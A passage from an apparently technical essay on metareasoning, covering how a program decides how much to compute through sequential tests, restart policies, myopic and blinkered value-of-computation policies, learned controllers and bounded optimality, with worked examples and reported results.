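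*Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) measures how much a single observation is worth. In the main version of the problem, jobs have no cost, but going over the limit forfeits everything earned so far. Checking the remaining capacity once can raise the expected value by a factor of up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The worst-case factor for unlimited checking is between 2 and 8.47. The paper notes that checks can be expensive, as with medical tests or repeated prompts to a language model. Gwern gives a similar example from queueing, where joining the shorter of two queues greatly reduces the longest delays compared with joining one at random, and choosing among more queues adds comparatively little.

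### Seeing the difference in time

In statistics, the number of observations a decision needs often becomes clear during sampling. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), by the statistician Abraham Wald, describes a test with no fixed sample size. The investigator first chooses how much risk of each wrong decision is acceptable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to act. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, when the choice is between two simple hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

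The saving can be large. Take the earlier planner, which simulates trips to find out whether a route's success rate is 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely at the start. Under Wald's test it could stop as soon as either outcome, success or failure, leads the other by four. The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of the better-supported rate, so the planner is wrong one time in 17, and it needs 10.6 simulations on average. A planner that fixes the number in advance and follows the majority needs 21 simulations to be as accurate.

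Here the right time to stop can vary by luck alone, even when the inputs are the same. Sometimes the first four simulations all agree, and sometimes they keep cancelling out. The planner can detect this by subtracting one number from another, which takes almost no computation. In other cases, the investigator needs data to find out how much data is necessary. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a survey that has to estimate average household spending on tobacco to within 10%. The number of households it needs depends on how much spending varies between them, and the survey itself may be the only way to find that out.

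Many solvers for logic puzzles search partly at random, and an unlucky run can spend a long time in an unproductive part of the search. Restarting with new random choices may then be faster. A designer can schedule the restarts in advance, or the solver can decide when to restart by monitoring its own progress. Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, proposed observing the first steps of a run, predicting how much longer it will take, and comparing this with the average length of a new run. According to *SAT solving techniques* (2018), a bibliography of the field, Henry Kautz and colleagues later found restart policies of this kind that improved performance by 40% to 65% over a well-known fixed schedule.

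A tool can choose well between continuing and restarting only if a failing run looks different from a slow one. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) describes two situations that look identical from outside. In both, a program has run for a while without success and has time for one more step, either of the current attempt or of a fresh one. In the first situation, the current attempt will succeed at the next step and a fresh attempt would need longer, so the program should continue. In the second, attempts succeed at their first step or never, so the program should restart. No rule based only on the lack of success so far can be right in both. If a fresh attempt in the second situation succeeds with probability *p*, any such rule must have a chance of success at least *p*/(1 + *p*) below that of the right choice in one of the two situations. This gap approaches one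 half as *p* approaches 1.

Even an accurate prediction may not help. Jain and Vedam consider a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent's current attempt will fail, and restarts the agent if so. With the monitor's accuracy held at 90%, restarting can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often fresh attempts succeed. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and the monitor is right about 90% of those and 90% of the rest. If fresh attempts never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points, because the monitor wrongly stops 5% of all attempts and gains nothing from restarting the others. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, the same monitor adds 35 points. In the example of easy and hard inputs, the loss from a classification error was easy to calculate because every value was known, but a real controller also has to estimate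 what the alternative is worth.

### What deciding costs

Choosing a solver also takes time, because a selector usually has to calculate features of the input first, such as the number of variables and constraints. Lindauer and colleagues report that on some industrial problems, calculating certain features can take more than half of the total time budget. Many entrants in the competitions first ran one or more solvers on a fixed schedule, and calculated the features only if that didn't solve the problem. Lindauer and colleagues scored selectors on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best solver for each problem, and 1 means using the single best solver for every problem. A selector can score above 1, which means it would have been better to use that single solver throughout.

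Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how a program should divide its limited time between metareasoning and solving the problem itself. Metareasoning can make the later problem-solving more effective, but it also leaves less time for that problem-solving.

A simple invented case shows that the best split depends on how much time there is. Suppose a planner can spend the start of its time choosing a search method, and each second of choosing makes the search faster by a fifth of its original speed. If the planner has *T* seconds and spends *m* of them choosing, it gets through as much as an ordinary search would in

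(*T* − *m*)(1 + 0.2*m*) seconds.

With 20 seconds available, the planner should spend 7.5 seconds choosing. It then does the equivalent of 31.25 seconds of ordinary search. With 10 seconds, it should spend 2.5 seconds choosing, and then does the equivalent of only 11.25 seconds of ordinary search. With 5 seconds or less, it should start searching immediately.

Time pressure makes wasted search more harmful, but it does the same to time spent choosing what to compute. The benefit of choosing can therefore fall abruptly. In the invented case, halving the available time from 20 seconds to 10 cuts that benefit from the equivalent of 11.25 extra seconds of search to 1.25. A tool under the heaviest pressure may thus be least able to spare time for deliberating about its own computation. It would need a very fast way of deciding, and exact metareasoning is no help, since *Definition and Complexity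 of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows that it's computationally hard even in basic settings.

The difficulty of choosing between methods also limits how many are worth having. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths find that the best number of decision-making systems for a mind depends on how variable the environment is and how difficult it is to decide which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design includes one fast system that doesn't deliberate and one slower, more accurate system that does.

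### The metareasoning gap

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) tested these trade-offs in simulation. A vehicle has to reach one corner of a windy 100-by-100 grid. At every step it either follows its current plan or pauses to improve it, and both choices carry a penalty. Like the robot in the radioactive area, the vehicle has the same metalevel problem as a self-directing tool.

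The controller estimates the value of one more round of planning from the results of the last round. The planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each possible move, and planning lowers these bounds. The controller assumes the next round will lower them by between zero and the amount the last round did. From this it calculates how likely the recommended move is to change and how much the change would save. The policy is myopic because it assumes the vehicle won't plan again afterwards. It doesn't need training.

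Lin and colleagues measure the potential gain with the *metareasoning gap*, which is the expected cost of following the initial rough plan without further planning, divided by the expected cost under the best possible mixture of planning and moving. Finding that best mixture is impractical, so they divide instead by the cost of a perfect plan that took no time to make, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

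| Grid | Cost of initial plan | Cost of perfect plan | Gap (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle stays put while planning; price of planning varies | 1089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Vehicle stays put while planning; price of moving varies | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Planning and moving are very expensive at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind pushes the vehicle while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| As above, with an extra wind that helps it recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

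They compared the controller with simpler rules, averaging over 1,000 runs. One rule plans for a fixed number of rounds at the start and then only moves. Another plans at each step with a fixed probability. When the vehicle stayed put while planning, the controller beat even the best-tuned versions of these rules at every penalty for planning. The simple rules did best with a lot of planning when the penalty was low and with little when it was high, but they included no way to find the right setting in advance.

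On the grid with an expensive start, planning and moving both cost 100 in the first cell, about ten times as much as elsewhere, so doing all the planning there was a very bad policy. The controller did as little planning as possible in that cell, moved to a cheaper one and planned on the way.

The controller gained little on the grid where the wind pushed the vehicle while it planned. The wind blew away from the goal almost everywhere, so it was best to plan very little, and a fixed one to three rounds of planning at the start was close to optimal. The controller did well in many runs, but its estimates were noisy and it sometimes planned for too long. The wind then carried the vehicle into new cells, where the controller had no earlier results to base an estimate on, so it had to plan again while the vehicle drifted further. The controller did much better with the extra wind to help it recover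 from such mistakes, even though the measured gap was smaller. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gap at the starting point is not an ideal measure of what metareasoning can achieve.

The gap is also weak evidence for letting a tool decide how much to compute, because it compares the best policy with no further planning. It can be large even if the same fixed amount of planning would suit every case. The comparison with tuned fixed rules is better evidence. The controller clearly beat those rules when the vehicle stayed put, but did not beat them when planning itself was dangerous. The experiments also count planning and moving against the controller, but not its own calculations. Lin and colleagues kept those calculations short, so this omission probably matters little here, but it would matter for a controller that needed a long calculation to make each decision.

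### The premises again

The first premise in the argument for self-direction, that computation costs something, is the only one that holds unconditionally. But it supports the argument less than it seems to, because higher costs can either increase or reduce the gain from adapting how much to compute.

The second premise, that the value of a computation varies between inputs, needs to be stronger. The value has to vary enough to change the best amount of computation, and adjusting that amount has to save more than it takes to tell the inputs apart. Both conditions can clearly be met for solvers that differ by a factor of 413, but are very unlikely to be met where the factor is 1.02.

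The third premise, that the tool is best placed to detect the variation, depends on the tool receiving a useful signal before it has done most of the computation. Often that signal is simple, such as a solved problem, a lead of four, or too little time left for the next job. The tool detects the signal, but its designer can decide beforehand how it should respond. Estimating the value of computation at run time has a clearer advantage in cases like the windy grid with varying prices, where the right amount of planning depends on the situation and no fixed setting works well throughout.

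## Can the value of a computation be calculated, and how good are the approximations?

A planner that chooses computations by their value must first calculate those values, which also takes computation. Checking whether that calculation is worth the time takes time too, and the theory provides no natural place to stop. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes this regress as a series of levels, where choosing optimally at one level requires solving a bigger problem at the level above, with more possible states and actions. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a general class of problems, optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning. Sezener therefore expects perfect metareasoning to do worse than none in many settings where the object-level program is already good, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer.

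Sezener expects a modest amount of metareasoning to work better than very little or a great deal, and compares it to training a neural network. Random changes to the network take almost no effort to choose but rarely help. Newton's method calculates a locally ideal change but takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent makes a rough improvement at each step and often does best, because it can take many rough steps in the time needed for one ideal step. This is only an analogy, and it applies to metareasoning only if rough estimates of a computation's value are both quick to make and good enough to act on.

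In practice the designer ends the regress by fixing a method for estimating the value of a computation, which the tool applies without deliberating about it. All the systems described below work this way, so even a self-directing tool depends on a choice its designer made in advance.

### Three hard problems

Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard exact metareasoning is in three settings, which they expect most real systems to face in some form.

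The first is dividing time among several problems. A newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and needs a route plan for each fleet by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each, which a program can improve. Suppose the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city from any given number of hours of computing. In the paper's example, it can save at most 2.5 with five hours, by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4, by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour allocation by adding an hour to the best five-hour one.

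Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best division is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and such a method for one would yield methods for all the others. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, a known NP-complete problem in which the task is to pick items with a total weight of at most *C* and a total value of at least *V*. For each item, they construct a computing job that produces nothing for as many hours as the item weighs, then gains one point an hour until it has gained the item's value, and then gains nothing more. They allow *C* + *V* hours in total and require *V* points.

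Suppose the knapsack holds a weight of 5, the target value is 7, and the items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5. The corresponding computing problem allows 12 hours and requires 7 points. Seven of the hours must produce points, so at most five can go to unproductive starts. The only solution is to finish the first two jobs, just as the only solution to the knapsack problem is to pack the first two items. Anyone who could always divide computing time perfectly could therefore solve every knapsack problem.

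The unproductive starts make the problem hard. If every job has diminishing returns, so that its performance profile is concave, the company can simply give each hour to the job that gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that returns usually diminish eventually, but many algorithms need a setup phase before they improve the solution. Others stall and then improve it again when they switch to a different kind of search.

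The second setting is choosing which option to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. The first site has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second has silver, worth 3, with probability 1/2, and the third has copper, worth 2, also with probability 1/2. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper would be worth less than the silver. If not, it should test for copper. Such problems are NP-hard even when the robot can test each site at most once, each test has only two results, and every site is worth −1, 0 or 1.

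In the third setting, a robot has to identify a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should act only if it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, which would prove that the gap is a staircase. It can drop an object and listen. A sound would rule out a canyon, and silence would rule out a staircase. It can also look for a way round the gap, and finding one would rule out a canyon.

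If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, since no other test can settle the matter alone. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and choose the second test based on the result. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with either of the other tests. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as planning for a long game in which every other move is random. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than any NP-complete problem.

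These results apply to whole families of problems, so a particular problem may still be easy. In the earlier choice between routes A and B to the airport, if each simulation has a cost of 0.01, the optimal policy never runs more than 22 of them, so there are only 276 possible combinations of successes and failures. A designer can work out the best decision for each combination once and store the answers.

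The first hardness result doesn't favour fixed schedules over self-direction either. The newspaper company knows everything in advance and only has to write a schedule. So a designer who wants the best fixed allocation faces the same problem, though usually with more time to solve it. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are "not intended as an argument against metareasoning", but show that the policies decision theory recommends aren't always feasible.

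### Looking one step ahead

The simplest approximation is the *myopic policy*, which values each computation as if the tool had to act immediately afterwards.

In the airport example, the myopic policy stops after one simulation, even if the cost *c* of each simulation is close to zero, because no single further result would make the planner switch routes. But two more results together could, and planning for that possibility gains 1/60 on average, at an expected cost of 4*c*/3, so continuing is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 0.0125.

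Stopping so early loses more value as the penalty for each simulation falls. At a penalty of 0.01, the myopic policy averages 0.573, close to the optimal policy's 0.577. At 0.001, it still stops after one simulation and averages 0.582, while a planner that always ran nine, without estimating the value of any computation, would average 0.605.

A tool that follows the myopic policy with correct probabilities will sometimes stop computing too early, but never too late. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too. This is because if computing once and then acting is better than acting now, the optimal policy can do at least that well by continuing. A companion theorem shows that stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The limit of 22 simulations comes from this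 theorem.

Neither theorem guarantees that the myopic policy chooses the right computation. With time for two tests, a myopic robot at the gap would first check whether it was indoors, because only that test has any value on its own. It would then do no better than 1/3. The guarantees the theorems do give also fail if the tool's probabilities are wrong. On the windy grid, Lin and colleagues' myopic controller sometimes planned for too long because its estimates were noisy.

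### Looking in one direction

The *blinkered policy* can look many computations ahead, but considers only one option at a time. For each option, it calculates what the planner could gain from any number of computations about that option, assuming the estimates of the other options stay the same. It then starts with the computation that has the highest value. In the airport example, only B is uncertain, so the blinkered policy is optimal.

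With 25 uncertain routes, this approach replaces one enormous problem with 25 small ones, each comparing a single route with the best alternative. The designer can solve them in advance for a range of alternatives. The method requires each computation to be informative about only one option, so it doesn't apply directly when two routes share a bridge, because a forecast for the bridge changes both estimates.

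*Selecting Computations* compares the blinkered policy with several others on problems with 25 options, over a wide range of penalties per simulation. One of the other policies is UCB1, a well-known rule for bandit problems. It scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more often, and tries the option with the highest score. Like other bandit rules, it simulates unpromising options too rarely.

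Each policy's score combined the utility it lost by missing the best option with a penalty for computing. The blinkered policy did significantly better than all the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1 chose its simulations poorly even when given a good rule for stopping.

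These policies need prior probabilities for how good the options are, which are often unavailable in games such as Go. *Selecting Computations* therefore derives upper limits on the value of computation that hold whatever the probabilities are, as long as every result lies between 0 and 1. Let *a* be the average result of the favourite option, *b* the average of another option, and *n* the number of times the program has simulated that other option. Then the value of simulating it *N* more times is at most

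(2*N*(1 − *a*) / *n*) × exp(−1.37(*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>*n*).

The factor 1 − *a* appears because no option can beat the favourite by more than that. The exponential is an upper limit on the probability that the other option will overtake the favourite, and this limit falls quickly as evidence accumulates. Suppose the favourite averages 0.7 and the other option averages 0.5. After 50 simulations of the other option, one more is worth at most about 0.0008. After 200, the limit is about 0.00000005, so the program has almost nothing to gain by simulating that option again. When each method had a fixed number of simulations to divide among 25 options, UCB1 always did considerably worse than rules based on such limits.

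### Othello and Go

Game programs were an early test of these ideas. The standard method, *alpha-beta search*, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald instead had their Othello program choose which positions to examine by estimating the net value of examining each one. Although they showed that the myopic assumption behind these estimates does not hold in general, the program soundly beat alpha-beta search and examined significantly fewer positions.

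The first version evaluated all possible replies to a position together. Russell later developed a version that evaluates them one at a time, so it can stop partway through. Both sides used the same method for scoring positions.

| Alpha-beta search depth | Wins for Russell's program | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
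| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the deeper search, the program needed to examine about one-sixtieth as many positions, but this figure comes from only eight games and counts positions, not time. Calculating the value of examining a position involves integrals over probability distributions, so each position takes more work. Russell kept this manageable by storing some calculations in tables and approximating the most difficult integral. He also adjusted the program's time penalty for each opponent until the program played at least as well as alpha-beta, so it didn't find the right penalty by itself.

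*Selecting Computations* reports a test on a 9-by-9 Go board with Pachi, a strong Go program. Pachi used UCT, a method that applies UCB1 at each level of a tree of possible moves. The researchers replaced UCT with value estimates for the first move and kept UCT for the rest of the tree. Their version stopped searching when no further simulation had an estimated value above a threshold. Both versions could save unused simulations for later moves.

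The modified program won 64% of its games against the original when each had 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves. It was also smaller with many more, because saving simulations for later helped little. As in Othello, people had to decide how much benefit justified more computation, in this case by running calibration games with different thresholds.

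### Plans with later choices

The Go program used value estimates only for the first move because a computation deeper in the tree has a more complicated effect. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, explain the difficulty with two rooms, one with two closed boxes and the other with five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money, and a visitor may choose one room and keep the contents of one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor has to choose a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside the boxes after entering. If every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best of two boxes contains 67 on average and the best of five contains 83.

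Sezener and Dayan call the value of a first move without further computing its *static value*, and its value with full knowledge its *dynamic value*. If a tool can do some computing later, the move's value lies between the two. For a driver, a road with many exits may be better than its current estimate, because the planner can compare the exits on the way.

Sezener and Dayan also object to measuring a computation's benefit only by whether it changes the first action, as Russell and Wefald's formula does. Suppose a driver's best first action after further search is still to take the motorway, but the search finds a better exit. The driver benefits, but the formula assigns the search no value because the first action is the same. Sezener and Dayan prove that a policy based on this measure and static values can stop too early and miss the best action, however much time it has. Their own measure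 includes improvements to later actions.

The tests used trees with 128 possible end points and a budget of at most 128 simulations. The version based on static values beat all the rival methods when similar end points tended to have similar values, a pattern only it could use. When the values were unrelated, it tied with one of the rivals. In a small game of peg solitaire, static values worked best with few simulations, and dynamic values did as well as the best existing method with many.

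*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) derives some familiar search methods from the value of computation. UCT follows from two simplifications. The first is to consider only whether a simulation changes the best choice at the current point in the tree, ignoring whether that affects the first move. The second is to replace the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each option's value. Tuisov makes a similar argument for weighted A\*, a common route-finding method that examines the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and a multiple of the estimated distance remaining. This choice maximizes an approximate value of computation if the program already has one complete route, every search step takes the same amount of computation, and the errors in the distance estimates follow the same distribution everywhere.

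A designer can therefore write a simple priority rule that approximates the value of computation without the tool calculating that value. This blurs the boundary between input-dependent computation and runtime metareasoning. However, a plausible rule can perform very badly. Tuisov proves that choosing whichever computation provides the most information can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

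Suppose a planner can check either which of two toll lanes is faster or whether a bridge is closed. The lanes are equally likely to be faster, and choosing the wrong one adds 10 seconds. The bridge has a one in ten chance of being closed, which would delay the driver by an hour. The toll-lane check provides more information because its result is harder to predict, but it saves an average of 5 seconds, while the bridge check saves an average of 6 minutes.

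### Learning what a computation is worth

Another approach is to learn an approximation from experience. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of three quantities: the myopic value, which is a lower limit; the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit; and the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns. They then subtract a multiple of the computation's cost. Their program learns the weights by trying different ones on many simulated problems.

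In problems with a single unknown quantity, the best weights depended on the penalty for each computation. With a penalty of 0.1, the myopic value alone gave an essentially perfect estimate. With a penalty of 0.001, the best estimate relied more on the value of perfect information, which reflects what a long series of computations might achieve.

They then tested the method on problems like the airport example, with two to five uncertain options and penalties for computation from 0.0001 to 0.1. A program that stopped immediately would score 0.5 on average, so the last column gives the share of the possible improvement over 0.5 that each method achieved.

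| Policy | Average score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | 100% |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 98% |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 96% |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 63% |
| General-purpose neural network | 0.58 | 50% |
| Always computes as much as possible | 0.20 | Worse than not computing |

Callaway and colleagues report that the learned mixture reached 99.1% of optimal performance. Stopping immediately would reach 76% on the same measure, so the differences between policies look small, but the learned mixture still did very well. It also works for planning several steps ahead, where the original blinkered policy doesn't apply. On those problems it averaged 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic policy. Computing the optimal policy took too long for all but the smallest of these problems.

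*DeepJEPA* (2026) trains a neural network to make such decisions inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the effects of possible actions. For each step of each plan it considers, the model can refine its prediction up to four times, continuing as long as the predicted gain from another refinement exceeds a threshold. The rule is myopic, and the model also learns from how much each refinement reduced the prediction error, which may differ from how much it improved the choice of plan. Tuisov's example is a reason to be careful with such substitutes.

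In *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for robots that keep moving while they plan. The controller chooses how many steps the robot takes with its current plan unchanged while it computes the next plan. More steps give the robot time to compute a better plan, but it can't react to changes while taking them. The table shows the share of simulated runs in which a ground robot reached its goal without a collision.

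| Scenario | Learned controller | Always 1 step | Always 5 steps | Always 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with three moving obstacles | 97% | 12% | 73% | 63% |
| Merging past another robot | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Five obstacles crossing the path | 99% | 78% | 92% | 8% |

No fixed interval worked well in all three scenarios. But a designer who knew the robot would only have to merge could have matched the controller's success rate by setting the interval to one step.

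Magnino and colleagues also tested what information the controller needed. The planner gave it statistics, such as whether a few candidate plans were much better than the rest and how soon a plan would run into trouble. Without these statistics, the success rate over all three scenarios fell from 98% to 86%, which supports the premise that a tool has useful information about its own progress. With only these statistics and no information about the robot's surroundings, the rate was 74%, so the statistics alone were not enough.

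In a simulated flight with a hanging load, the controller succeeded in 80% of trials, while every fixed interval failed. When a robot arm had to push a block onto a target, the controller chose eight steps every time. That was also the best fixed setting, so learning to choose made no difference to performance. The simulation had no disturbances and the planner's model was exact, so there was little reason to vary the computation.

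### What intractability rules out

The hardness results mean that a tool can't reasonably be required to always choose its computations optimally. Choosing them by estimated value can still make sense, because an approximation only has to save more computation than it uses. The simple approximations are fast, and the better ones come close to the optimum in small problems where researchers can calculate it. There is less evidence for large problems, where nobody can calculate the optimum and researchers can only compare approximations with each other.

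Most of these comparisons also leave out the time spent choosing. Callaway and colleagues included it in a test of their tornado example, with 10 or 30 cities and 24 hours to decide. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next one took about a thousandth of a second for 10 cities and three thousandths for 30. Even when the researchers assumed it took 3.6 seconds, choosing reduced the number of simulations the manager could run by at most one. The learned policy led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, for both numbers of cities and every simulation length tested. However, an even spread is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training the policy, which designers do once for many uses.

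Choosing which computation to run is easy to justify when a single simulation takes hours, but much harder when each computation is short. Sezener and Dayan warn that their method may be worthwhile only if simulations take a lot of computation. Suppose a route planner can examine a junction in a millionth of a second. If it spent a thousandth of a second choosing each junction, it could have examined a thousand junctions in that time. It would have to choose junctions in large batches or use a rule simple enough to apply in almost no time.

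## Could the designer fix the computations in advance instead?

A designer can decide in advance what a planner will compute, so that the planner does not have to choose its computations. The main theoretical work behind this alternative is *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, in which Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should look for the best program instead of having the program find the best computation each time.

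### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer might set for a system. A *perfectly rational* system always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the classical standard. A perfectly rational planner would display the best route the instant the driver entered a destination. No real computer can do this except in trivial problems.

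A *calculatively rational* system eventually returns the choice that was right when it started calculating. A route planner could meet this standard even if it didn't return the right route for this morning's drive until next week.

*Metalevel rationality* is their reading of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the system carries out the best combination of computations and then acts on the result. This standard counts the time the object-level computations take, but assumes that finding the best combination takes no time.

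*Bounded optimality* is the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Let *M* be the machine and *L*<sub>M</sub> the set of all programs it can run. The designer expects various situations *E*, with probabilities *p*(*E*), and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in situation *E*. The bounded-optimal program is then

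*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>M</sub></sub> Σ<sub>E</sub> *p*(*E*) *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

Some program always meets this standard, because the search covers only programs that the machine can run. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory plays tournament chess against grandmasters. Its memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs. Most can't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score, though nobody knows which.

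The formula also counts the time a program spends on metareasoning. If the planner takes two seconds to choose a search method, the driver gets the route two seconds later, and *V* falls. This deals with the regress described earlier, because the score covers all levels of deliberation together and the designer doesn't have to justify each one separately.

The designer does the maximization in the formula before the tool runs. The chosen program might not maximize anything itself, and it doesn't need to contain the utility function the designer uses to judge it.

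Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when the designer is preparing for a single decision in a single situation, because the best program is then the one that carries out the best deliberation for that decision. They can differ when the program must make many decisions. A quick rule for choosing computations will sometimes choose badly, and a metalevel rational planner could never justify using it on a trip where a better deliberation was possible. A bounded-optimal planner may use it on every trip, because the time saved on other trips makes up for the mistakes. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the move in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules.

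### Two theorems in favour of a fixed choice

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can find the best program. The model in the 1995 paper is of this kind. A machine faces a series of separate problems and has several *decision procedures*, each of which recommends an action. Each procedure has a running time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the average utility of following its recommendation immediately. A program is a fixed list of procedures that the machine runs in order. When the machine has to act, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

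Russell and Subramanian prove two theorems about this model that count against the strong claim:

- If the deadline is known, the best program is a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time.
- If there is no deadline but each unit of time costs a fixed amount *c*, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest *q* − *ct*.

The program follows only one recommendation, so running any other procedure takes time without affecting the result.

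Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of six seconds, the designer should install the five-second procedure. With no deadline and a penalty of 0.05 per second, the net scores are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the designer should install the seven-second one. Computation time matters in this example and the procedures differ a lot, yet letting the tool choose among them at run time would not improve the result.

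Both theorems depend on the assumption that each procedure has one average quality. In the model, running a procedure provides a recommendation but no evidence about the particular input, so the program can't find out that this trip is easy or that two procedures agree. The model therefore contradicts the second premise of the argument for self-direction, which is that the value of a computation varies from one input to the next.

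In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, a designer following the second theorem would use ten units of computation on every input. A tool that could recognize a right answer did much better by stopping early, but the model doesn't cover such tools.

Recent evidence from language models suggests the assumption can be far from true. A *harness*, or *scaffold*, is the software around a language model that controls what the model reads, which other programs it can call and when it stops. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that used the same model on the same 300 software problems. The best one solved 147, but between them the five solved 184. A designer who picked the harness with the best average would miss the other 37. Some of these are probably due to luck, since a language model's output is partly random and a second run of the best harness might have solved a few more.

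### What an uncertain deadline changes

A single procedure is no longer always best when the deadline is unknown. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the program receives a signal when it arrives. The program then acts on the best recommendation it has, or gets nothing if no procedure has finished.

Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of running all three procedures in order. The first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would finish after 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, when the program has a recommendation of quality 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, when the program has one of quality 0.5. The expected value is

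0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The five-second procedure alone does as well as the sequence. It has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The example therefore shows how to value a sequence, but not that a sequence can be better than a single procedure.

The tie occurs because all three procedures provide the same quality per second, 0.1. Running the two-second procedure first gives the program a result to use if the deadline arrives during the next procedure, which adds 0.10. It also delays the five-second procedure by two seconds, which subtracts 0.10. If the short procedure took only one second, the sequence would be worth 0.30, while the best single procedure would still be worth 0.25. With a uniform deadline, running a short procedure before a longer one helps if the short one provides more quality per second.

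A program that knew the deadline each time could pick the best procedure that would fit, and would average 0.37. Studying the problem itself more closely could not make up this difference of 0.12, because the missing information is about the deadline, and the user may well have it.

The designer can find the best sequence in advance. At least one best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, so the designer needs to consider only sequences in that order. For 40 procedures with whole-number running times from 1 to 40, there are still about a trillion such sequences, but Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best one in roughly a million steps. At run time, the tool only has to follow the sequence until the signal arrives.

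### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences in a simulation of a machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the postcode on each letter, reads it with a neural network, and sends the letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one by its best reading so far, or reject it if it has no reading. A real sorter of the time used one neural network.

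The simulated designer could choose from 40 networks with different running times. Networks that ran longer were more accurate, with diminishing returns. A network that ran for one second read 59% of postcodes correctly, and one that ran for two seconds read 83%. These accuracies came from an assumed formula, not from measurements.

The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute, where the sequence achieved about 7% more utility on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a quick network at its start had usually produced some reading before time ran out. The sequence's advantage grew when the time between letters varied more.

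The whole 7% gain came from better planning by the designer. Neither program accounted for how hard a letter was to read, so a clearly typed postcode got the same treatment as a scrawl. A sorter that stopped as soon as its network was confident might do better still, but the model cannot represent one.

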